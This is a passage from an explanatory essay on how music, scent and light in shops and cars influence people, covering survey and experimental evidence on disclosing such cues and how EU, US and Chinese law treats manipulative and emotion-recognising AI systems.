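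A shop that plays music to increase sales wants customers' money, though customers still choose whether to pay. So support for hidden health messages doesn't show that people would accept hidden sales music.

Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017), in *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, put the same questions to about 1,000 people in each of eight more countries. Approval of the subliminal messages was very high in China and South Africa, and majorities also approved in Australia and Brazil. Opposition was stronger in Canada, Japan and Russia. The researchers had expected most people to reject the messages and could not explain why so many approved. They suggest that people in some countries may not find subliminal advertising especially troubling, or may think the health benefits justify it. They also warn that some Chinese respondents may have felt pressure to approve of government policies,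 even in an anonymous survey.

Respondents could only approve or disapprove, so someone with a mild preference counted as much as someone who was outraged. Respondents also weren't told who had proposed each policy, and Reisch and Sunstein cite research in which approval of nudges rose when experts were behind them and seemed to have good intentions. People might well accept slow music from a hospital but object to the same music in a casino.

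Approving of a policy also differs from consenting to it, and the 54% of Italians who approved couldn't consent for the other 46%.

### Rooms that read people's moods

A much smaller study is closer to the subject. In *Towards Smart Workplaces*, Wu, Cmentowski and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people in eight groups at a university after their meetings, asking about an imagined workspace that would sense a group's mood and respond to it.

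People saw some uses for the system, such as playing music to suit the group's mood and re-engaging colleagues whose attention had drifted. But they wanted it to assist them, not to impose changes. One said it could understand the general mood but "shouldn't force interactions or mood changes".

Some had already worked in an office that adjusted itself. Its automatic curtains and lights disrupted meetings, and colleagues disagreed about how bright the room should be. One person wanted the system to show why the curtains were opening or closing. People object to curtains partly because they can see them move. A lamp that gradually became warmer might draw fewer complaints even if it affected their mood more.

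Most participants worried about sharing personal information such as heart rate and mood, especially if a supervisor could see it. They preferred a general reading for the whole group. The car users interviewed by Li, Yu and Yang, however, were less worried about bodily signals than about cameras and microphones. This may be because drivers in private cars are not with a supervisor who decides on their promotion.

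Wu and colleagues interviewed people in groups, three of which included doctoral students and their supervisors, so some students may have been reluctant to say what they thought about their supervisor knowing their mood. All 26 participants came from one university, so the interviews are useful for identifying concerns but not for estimating how common they are. Shoppers may well have different concerns, since they can leave a shop but usually don't know what sensors it is using.

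### When shoppers become suspicious

Marketing researchers use the term "inference of manipulative intent" for customers' suspicion that a shop's surroundings are there to manipulate them. They measure this suspicion with a short questionnaire.

In an experiment reported in *When atmospherics lead to inferences of manipulative intent* (Lunardo and Mbengue, 2013), people were more likely to suspect manipulation when the parts of a shop's environment did not fit together. Those who suspected it thought the retailer had less integrity and had a worse opinion of the shop and its atmosphere. *The evoking power of servicescapes* (Lunardo, Roux and Chaney, 2016) found that suspicious customers were also less inclined to shop there.

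Too much stimulation can have a similar effect. In *In-store arousal and consumers’ inferences of manipulative intent in the store environment*, highly arousing surroundings made people more suspicious, and suspicious people reported less pleasure and less desire to stay and explore. The effect on suspicion varied with age.

The last part of that chain is less certain than the first, because the researchers varied how arousing the shop was but did not separately vary how suspicious people were. Loud, busy surroundings could have annoyed people directly, and annoyed people may be quicker to suspect the shop's motives. To test the effect of suspicion, researchers would have to keep the shop the same and change only what people believed about its purpose.

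These experiments also suggest that suspicion is a poor detector of manipulation, because it seems to depend on whether the surroundings look odd or overdone, not on what the owner intends. An honest but clumsy shopkeeper could make customers suspicious, while software that found exactly the right music might not. The arousal paper advises shops to design surroundings that customers don't believe are manipulative. A shop could do this by manipulating people less or by making the manipulation harder to spot.

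If disclosure makes customers suspicious, owners have a financial reason to keep quiet. Suppose, as an invented example, that music raises spending by 3% among customers who suspect nothing and lowers it by 10% among those who feel manipulated. If $s$ is the share who feel manipulated, the overall change in percent is

$$G = 3(1-s) - 10s = 3 - 13s.$$

The shop loses money once about 23% of customers feel manipulated. If a sign raised the share from 5% to 15%, the gain would fall from about 2.4% to 1.1%, even though the music worked just as well on everyone else. Few owners would put up such a sign voluntarily, even if most customers didn't mind it.

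### Does a cue still work once people know about it?

Most experiments on disclosing a nudge have used default options, where one answer is already selected. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, had people fill in a hypothetical form about the treatment they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The defaults still influenced choices.

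In a laboratory experiment, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018, *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*) found that a preselected amount led people to contribute more towards cutting carbon emissions. The researchers told some people that the amount might influence them, others why it had been preselected, and others both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the effect.

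Some evidence also comes from real shops. For *Nudging healthy food choices* (2016), Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder had one railway station snack shop move healthy food to the till, and another do the same with a sign explaining why. Both sold more healthy food than a third shop that changed nothing. But each condition had only one shop, so other differences between the shops could explain the result.

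These findings are encouraging for anyone who wants to use nudges openly, but they may not apply to shops that use music and scent to sell more. Customers have little reason to resist a sign explaining that the fruit is by the till to help them eat well, but they might react differently to one explaining that the music is there to make them spend more. Defaults also save people effort whether or not they know about them, whereas music and scent work at least partly through feelings.

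People may be able to discount a feeling once they know where it came from. In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people interviewed by telephone were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather. Much larger surveys have since found little or no effect of weather on life satisfaction, so the original result may not be reliable. The idea is still worth testing in the reassuring taxi. The operator could tell passengers that the scent is meant to relax them and has nothing to do with how well the car drives. Passengers might then enjoy feeling calm without treating it as evidence that they are safe.

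Very few studies have tested whether telling people about music, light or scent changes its effect, and the closest ones have conflicting results. AmbientBreath's cues seemed to work better once they were explained. Altering speakers' voices affected only those who had not noticed the change. In the second-hand clothes shop, noticing a smell was unrelated to spending.

These results could all be correct, because the cues work in different ways. An explanation can teach a driver to follow a breathing guide, but it stops a speaker from mistaking an altered voice for her own. It may not change the effect of a pleasant smell. A designer would need to know how a cue works before deciding how to disclose it.

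It also matters whether people learn about the cue, its purpose or who benefits. Klenk adds the question of how the influence was generated, which is important when software has chosen the music.

| What the shop discloses | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The cue | "We scent this shop" | Buyers who noticed a smell in the clothes shop did not spend less |
| Its purpose | "This music is meant to make you stay longer" | Defaults survived similar explanations |
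| Who benefits | "Longer visits increase our sales" | Customers who suspect manipulation trust a shop less |
| How it was chosen | "Software picked this song after reading customers' faces" | Rodgers and colleagues hid such technology in case customers behaved differently |

The evidence on telling customers who benefits and how software chose the music is indirect. It concerns suspicion and a researcher's precaution, not what customers do after reading a notice.

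A good test would assign shops or days at random to no cue, an unexplained cue or an explained one. It would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of $\Delta$ between two groups, researchers need roughly

$$n = \frac{15.7}{\Delta^2}$$

people in each. If the unexplained music has an effect of $d = 0.2$, about 390 people per group are enough to detect it. If the sign halves the effect, the difference between explained and unexplained music is only 0.1, and detecting that takes about 1,570 people per group, or more if customers on the same day hear the same music. When a small experiment finds that disclosure made "no significant difference", the cue may therefore have lost half its effect without the researchers being able to tell.

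### How designers treat what they learn about people

Designers could reduce the guesswork about what people accept by stating what a system does with their feelings and whom it serves. In the October 2026 review of 134 interactive systems, Akhtar scored each on whether users' pauses, emotions and reflections serve the users themselves.

Thirteen systems scored zero because they covertly influenced people, watched them or exposed their feelings or behaviour. They include BrightBeat, EmotionCheck and the voice-altering system that Costa and colleagues tested during arguments. Others exposed people, such as a system that counted smiles in public places and a shirt that displayed the wearer's arousal without her control. One of the thirteen, Fit4life, was a deliberate criticism of persuasive technology.

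Another 56 papers did not report what happened to the emotions, reflections or behavioural data the systems collected. A further 63 described some practice, such as storing data locally, without making it a design commitment. Only two systems had an explicit commitment to serve the user.

These figures don't show how common covert influence is, because Akhtar chose well-known examples rather than a random sample. The two people who scored the systems agreed on 92% of them, but almost every system received the same middle score, so they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57, against 0.667). Also, if a paper doesn't discuss data, that doesn't mean anybody misused them.

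People who tried BrightBeat wanted to use it again, so a zero on Akhtar's score does not mean that users objected, either. The score measures how a system treats people, and people can be content with a system that treats them worse than it should.

In the review, none of the 41 systems that let the user decide when to interact scored zero, compared with 10 of the 51 in which the system or its designer decided. A calming car that acts whenever it detects anger belongs to the second group. Its designer could bring it closer to the first by letting the driver start the calming programme herself, as Mercedes-Benz and BMW do.

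The second scorer also found seven systems that inferred how people felt but gave them no way to dispute the inference. An "I'm not angry" button in a car would let the driver correct a mistake immediately, and the carmaker would learn how often its software was wrong about her mood.

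## What the law forbids, permits and requires

Few designers promise to use what they learn about people's feelings only for those people's benefit, so their legal duties matter. The European Union's AI Act has the most relevant rules, because it restricts both covert influence and software that infers emotions. Article 5(1)(a) bans the most harmful AI manipulation, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

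The fullest explanation of the ban is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as non-binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

### What Article 5(1)(a) bans

A practice is illegal under Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all of these conditions:

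1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or have that objective. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people make one they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

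The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats the causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm as a fifth condition. A scent diffuser on a timer fails the first condition because it is not an AI system.

The Commission describes subliminal techniques broadly, to include cases where a person is unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effect on her decisions. Slow music in a supermarket could fit that description, even though shoppers can hear it. But most of the Commission's examples are cues that people cannot consciously perceive, such as words masked by other sounds. The examples include sounds, images and touch but not smell, so although the Act doesn't exclude scent, a regulator investigating a scented taxi would have no example to rely on.

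Audible music fits more easily under "purposefully manipulative" techniques. One of the Commission's examples is background audio that changes people's mood, perhaps by making them more anxious, and so influences their behaviour enough to cause significant harm. The category also covers influence that people know about but cannot control or resist, so a shop would not automatically avoid the ban by putting up a sign about its music.

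Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A wristband that passes off slow taps as the wearer's own heartbeat would probably qualify. A soothing song is harder to call deceptive, because it contains no claim that could be false.

Despite the word "purposefully", the ban does not require anyone to intend the distortion or the harm. The technique only has to have that effect, and the Commission notes that software can learn to manipulate people from its training data without anyone wanting it to. The shop owner who only told the software to increase sales could not escape the ban by showing that nobody had planned to trick customers. This makes the law stricter than the philosophical accounts on which manipulation must be intentional.

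Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. This exception would not help the shop much, because the software keeps songs precisely because they change what customers do, which is hardly incidental.

The distortion also has to be substantial. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. Customers who don't know that software picked the music lack the last of these, but they can still be able to decide whether they want a jumper.

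Regulators judge a system's influence by its likely effect on an average member of the group it targets, and do not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. A case based on the average shopper would be weak, because music had only a small average effect on intentions and spending in the pooled experiments. Where a system tailors its influence to one person, regulators can consider its effect on that person instead, which would make a taxi with a single passenger easier to investigate than a crowded shop.

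Researchers can still study subliminal cues in the laboratory. The exemption for product development does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a shop could not avoid the ban by describing its trials of new songs on customers as product testing.

### Why most shop music is legal

A shop can manipulate its customers without breaking Article 5(1)(a), because the ban applies only if significant harm is also likely. The Commission imagines advertising software that secretly infers consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. It calls this manipulation, and the selling shop does something very similar.

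The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. Buying a jumper that can be returned the next week is not a serious harm by any of these measures.

The Commission accepts that the scale of a harm matters, but adds that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. On this reading, a chain that took an extra $1.20 on each of a million visits would not cause significant harm, because each loss is trivial.

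Repeated losses to the same person are different, because the Commission says even short-lived effects can matter if they occur frequently. In the earlier casino example, scent cost a gambler an extra $36 per visit on average, which would come to $1,872 a year for someone who went every week. A casino whose software released scent whenever a gambler seemed about to stop would be much more likely to break the law than a clothes shop.

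The guidelines also give the example of an online music platform that infers users' emotions and recommends songs to suit their moods, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission thinks significant harm is unlikely because users are "just listening to music". This reasoning supports a carmaker that offers calming playlists more than it supports the shop, because the shop's customers are also spending money.

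*Recital 29*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, gives shops further protection. Under it, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with applicable law. Background music is certainly common, but covert mood sensing is less so. A shop that broke data protection law to sense customers' moods could not rely on the recital.

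Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in a significantly harmful way, even if the system doesn't impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. But it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which can include being heavily in debt. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. Tiredness is presumably excluded for the same reason, so a shop that saved its most effective songs for exhausted customers would have to be judged under Article 5(1)(a).

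In *Regulating the Unseen*, Denemark (2025) criticises "significant harm" as ambiguous and notes that the Act does not classify subliminal systems as high-risk. The second point matters more for ambient cues, because the Act has no intermediate category with lighter duties for covert influence that falls short of significant harm, unless the system also reads people's emotions.

### When software reads emotions

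The rules on emotion recognition apply whether or not anyone suffers significant harm. The Act defines emotion recognition as using AI to identify or infer a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data. This includes data about the person's body or movements, such as facial expression, voice, heartbeat or gait, even if the data don't reveal who the person is.

Software recognises an emotion when it concludes from a smile that a customer is happy, but not when it only records the smile. A company can't avoid the rules by describing anger as an "angry attitude". It probably can't avoid them by measuring only arousal either, since the Commission names "emotional arousal" as an emotion in an example about monitoring online exams.

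Fatigue and pain count as physical states. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) therefore exclude a camera that detects a drowsy driver to prevent an accident. They include a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood and suggests improvements, even if only the wearer sees the results.

A sleepy driver and a bored one could produce the same low arousal reading. If the car plays fast music because it classifies the driver as sleepy, it is detecting a physical state, but if it classifies the driver as bored, it is probably recognising an emotion. Carmakers therefore have a reason to describe mood features as fatigue detection, and a regulator would have to check what the software estimates.

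The Act is less clear about systems that respond to a person's body without identifying an emotion. The breathing guides tested at MIT, for example, switched on when a driver breathed faster than a set rate. A carmaker could argue that such a system only measures breathing, but that argument looks weak if the purpose is to detect stress.

Most emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, so the provider must manage its risks, control the quality of its data and allow for human oversight. Article 5(1)(f) bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. "Workplace" includes shops and cars, so a supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its cashiers look happy. This ban does not cover inferring customers' emotions.

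That creates a practical problem for the selling shop, because its cameras also film staff. The Commission accepts that systems meant for other people will sometimes capture employees, as at a football stadium, but expects the business to take steps to avoid this and to make sure that staff don't suffer as a result. The shop would need to exclude its employees from the analysis and could not use any accidental readings to assess them.

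A lorry driver's cab is a workplace too. An employer who wanted the cab to detect rage would have to rely on the safety exception, which covers only the protection of life and health. The Commission reads this exception narrowly. It rules out general monitoring of stress, but may accept monitoring where stress creates a specific danger, as with hazardous machinery. The employer would also have to show that no less intrusive method would work. The simulator studies make this difficult, because they provide little evidence that calming music makes driving safer.

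The Act regulates sensing customers' emotions more tightly than influencing them, so a shop can avoid all these rules by removing its cameras. Software that chooses music from sales figures uses no biometric data, so it is not emotion recognition, even if it makes tired customers spend more. The shop may not lose much by switching, since reading individual faces adds little when everyone hears the same song.

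Another possible way round the rules is to measure the room as a whole instead of each person in it. The Commission distinguishes analysing the general noise and mood at a place from inferring the emotions of particular people. But a system that reads individual faces and then combines the results, as in the Commission's example of concert security, is still doing emotion recognition. A shop could probably use a noise meter to judge how lively its customers were, but it could not claim to be measuring only "the crowd" if its software first classified each face.

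### What people must be told

Since 2 August 2026, businesses that use emotion recognition have had to tell everyone exposed to it, including children. The European Commission (2026) explains in its final transparency guidelines that they must do so clearly and no later than the first exposure. They may use signs, icons, speech or a message on a screen. The Commission gives the example of a visible notice at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras estimate visitors' ages.

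The AI Act does not require a shop to explain in the notice why it uses the system. The shop could comply by putting up a sign that says "emotion recognition in operation", without mentioning the music, the sales target or who benefits. Data protection law does require businesses to tell people why they are processing their personal data, so a shop that handled such data would have to add that information.

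Another transparency rule gives people the right to know when they are interacting with an AI system, but it excludes systems that work only in the background, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. People must therefore be told that a chatbot is AI, but not that software is using sales data to choose the songs they hear.

Providers of software that composes music must also add machine-readable marks showing that the audio is artificial. Shoppers can't hear these marks. Music that a car generates on the spot and never records may be exempt if marking it is not technically feasible and the occupants know that AI generated it.

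Sony's proposed scent advertising would fall under a related rule. Estimating passengers' age and gender from camera images is biometric categorisation, which people must also be told about. It is not high-risk, because age and gender are not among the sensitive characteristics that trigger the stricter duties. A child in the back seat would be entitled to a notice about the camera, but the notice would not have to disclose that a chocolate scent was being used to advertise to them.

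### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. The regulation was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, says it took effect on 27 July. It postponed some duties but did not change the rules on manipulation or on notices about emotion recognition.

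| Rule | Applies from | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on significantly harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Marks on AI-generated audio | 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 |
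| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI made to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the extra time for marking content does not apply to the other transparency duties. So for the next year, a company can sell an emotion-recognition system without meeting the high-risk requirements, but a shop that uses it must already put up a notice.

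### Other European laws

Older laws still apply alongside the AI Act, and some are better suited to a shop that uses music, light or scent to sell more. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision she otherwise wouldn't have. It doesn't require significant harm, so leading her to buy an unwanted jumper could be enough. The EU's Court of Justice has counted entering a shop as such a decision, which suggests that staying longer might also count.

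The shop would still have a reasonable defence. The average consumer in this test is fairly well informed and observant, and presumably knows that shops play music to create a pleasant atmosphere. The case would be stronger against a shop that concealed that software was reading customers' faces to choose the music, because customers might want to know this before deciding whether to stay.

Data protection law governs the data these systems collect about people. It defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, covering only data that can identify somebody. A camera that estimates mood without recognising anyone may therefore fall outside the strictest rules, although images of identifiable people are still personal data. Pulse readings from a driver's watch probably count as health data, for which a company will usually need explicit consent.

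Consent under this law must be free, specific and informed, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. A driver could give such consent by switching on a clearly described feature. A customer who walks past a sign into a shop is much less likely to have consented, because she has done nothing to show that she agrees.

The shop might claim instead that it has a legitimate interest in using the data to sell more. In 2023 the Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Meta, which wanted to personalise advertising with data collected outside its own social network. The court held that Meta needed users' consent. It based its decision partly on how much data Meta was processing, so the ruling doesn't settle the matter for a shop that deletes each image after a second.

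In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints over software that estimated callers' emotions from recordings, partly because the bank had not properly informed them. The software ranked calls for follow-up and did not try to change how anyone felt, but the case shows that data protection regulators could act against secret mood sensing before the AI Act.

The EU's audiovisual media directive bans subliminal techniques in commercial messages on television and video services, whether or not they cause significant harm. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the AI guidelines draw on this ban in their example of images flashed during a video. But the directive covers audiovisual media, so it does not apply to a shop's loudspeakers or a scent released in a car.

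The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law aimed at problems such as manipulative website design, might not close the gap. It focuses on digital services, so it may not cover music in a physical shop. The Future of Privacy Forum still described it in 2026 as not yet published, and even a published proposal would not bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states had agreed on it. Proposed changes to the EU's data protection law are not yet law either, as White & Case note, so the existing consent rules still apply.

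### The United States and China

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5(1)(a), but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

This test could treat the selling shop more harshly than the EU's ban does. Under the agency's longstanding policy, a small harm to a large number of people can be a substantial injury, so the extra $1.20 from each of a million visits could qualify. Customers also can't easily avoid an influence they don't know about. But the agency would have to show that the extra spending injured them, which is hard if they like what they bought.

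State laws are more specific. Illinois requires companies to get written permission before they collect scans of face geometry, and people can sue for damages if a company doesn't. Whether this covers cameras that read mood is disputed. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the law does not apply to face data that cannot identify anyone. Since January 2026, Texas has banned AI systems that intentionally encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The ban was clearly not meant for music that encourages people to buy wine.

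China's Personal Information Protection Law allows images from cameras in public places to be used only for public security, unless the person filmed gives separate consent. A shop that used its security cameras to choose music would therefore need each customer's consent, and a sign would not be enough.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The rules would ban using emotional traps to lead people into unreasonable decisions. They are aimed at companion chatbots. They might apply to a car's voice assistant that comforts an upset driver, but probably not to a cabin that silently dims the lights.

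### The three test cases under EU law

Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025, according to another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series. Anyone affected can complain to them. But no regulator appears to have published a decision applying Article 5(1)(a) to music, light or scent, so the verdicts below are predictions.

| Question | Calming car | Selling shop with cameras | Shop using only sales data | Reassuring taxi |
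|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it use a banned type of technique? | Doubtful if the owner switched it on | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| Does it materially distort decisions? | Unlikely | Unsettled | Unsettled | Possible |
| Is significant harm likely? | Unlikely | Usually not | Usually not | Depends on the taxi's safety |
| Does it recognise emotions? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must somebody tell people about the sensing? | Not a private owner | Yes | No | Yes |

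Article 5(1)(a) would almost certainly not prohibit the calming car. The Commission says that even subliminal techniques for learning a language are not manipulative if the user knows about them and freely agrees to their use, and an owner who chose to be calmed is in a similar position. Someone who borrows the car has not agreed, but the music is more likely to help her think than to impair her decisions.

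Suppose the slow music made a tired driver drowsy and she crashed. The harm would be serious, but Article 5(1)(a) covers only harm that follows from a decision the technique distorted, and falling asleep is not a decision. Product safety law would be a better way to hold the carmaker responsible.

Passengers in the car have little protection. Whoever uses an emotion recognition system must tell people about it, but the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. An owner therefore doesn't have to mention the camera when driving a friend, though she does if she drives paying passengers for a living. A carmaker that controlled the system remotely might also count as a user, but the Commission's guidelines do not cover that case.

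The shop with cameras comes close to the Commission's example of manipulation, but is probably still legal under Article 5(1)(a) because the losses are small. It must still put up a notice, avoid analysing its staff and have a lawful basis for processing customers' images. If it removes the cameras, it no longer has these three duties, though customers will hear much the same music. The main constraint would then be unfair commercial practices law, which no regulator seems to have applied to a playlist.

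The taxi passenger's crucial decision is whether to stay in the vehicle, and she needs to know the risks to decide properly. A scent that raises her trust regardless of how the taxi drives could leave her worse informed about those risks than her own unease would. Chen and colleagues did not test whether passengers would ignore bad driving, so a regulator would have little direct evidence that the scent distorts anyone's behaviour.

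If it does, whether the operator has broken Article 5(1)(a) depends more on the braking software than on the scent. In a taxi that drives safely, a falsely reassured passenger arrives unharmed and the operator has not broken the article. If the taxi often makes dangerous mistakes, the same scent could keep her in her seat until she is injured, and the operator could be liable even if it only meant to make the ride more pleasant.
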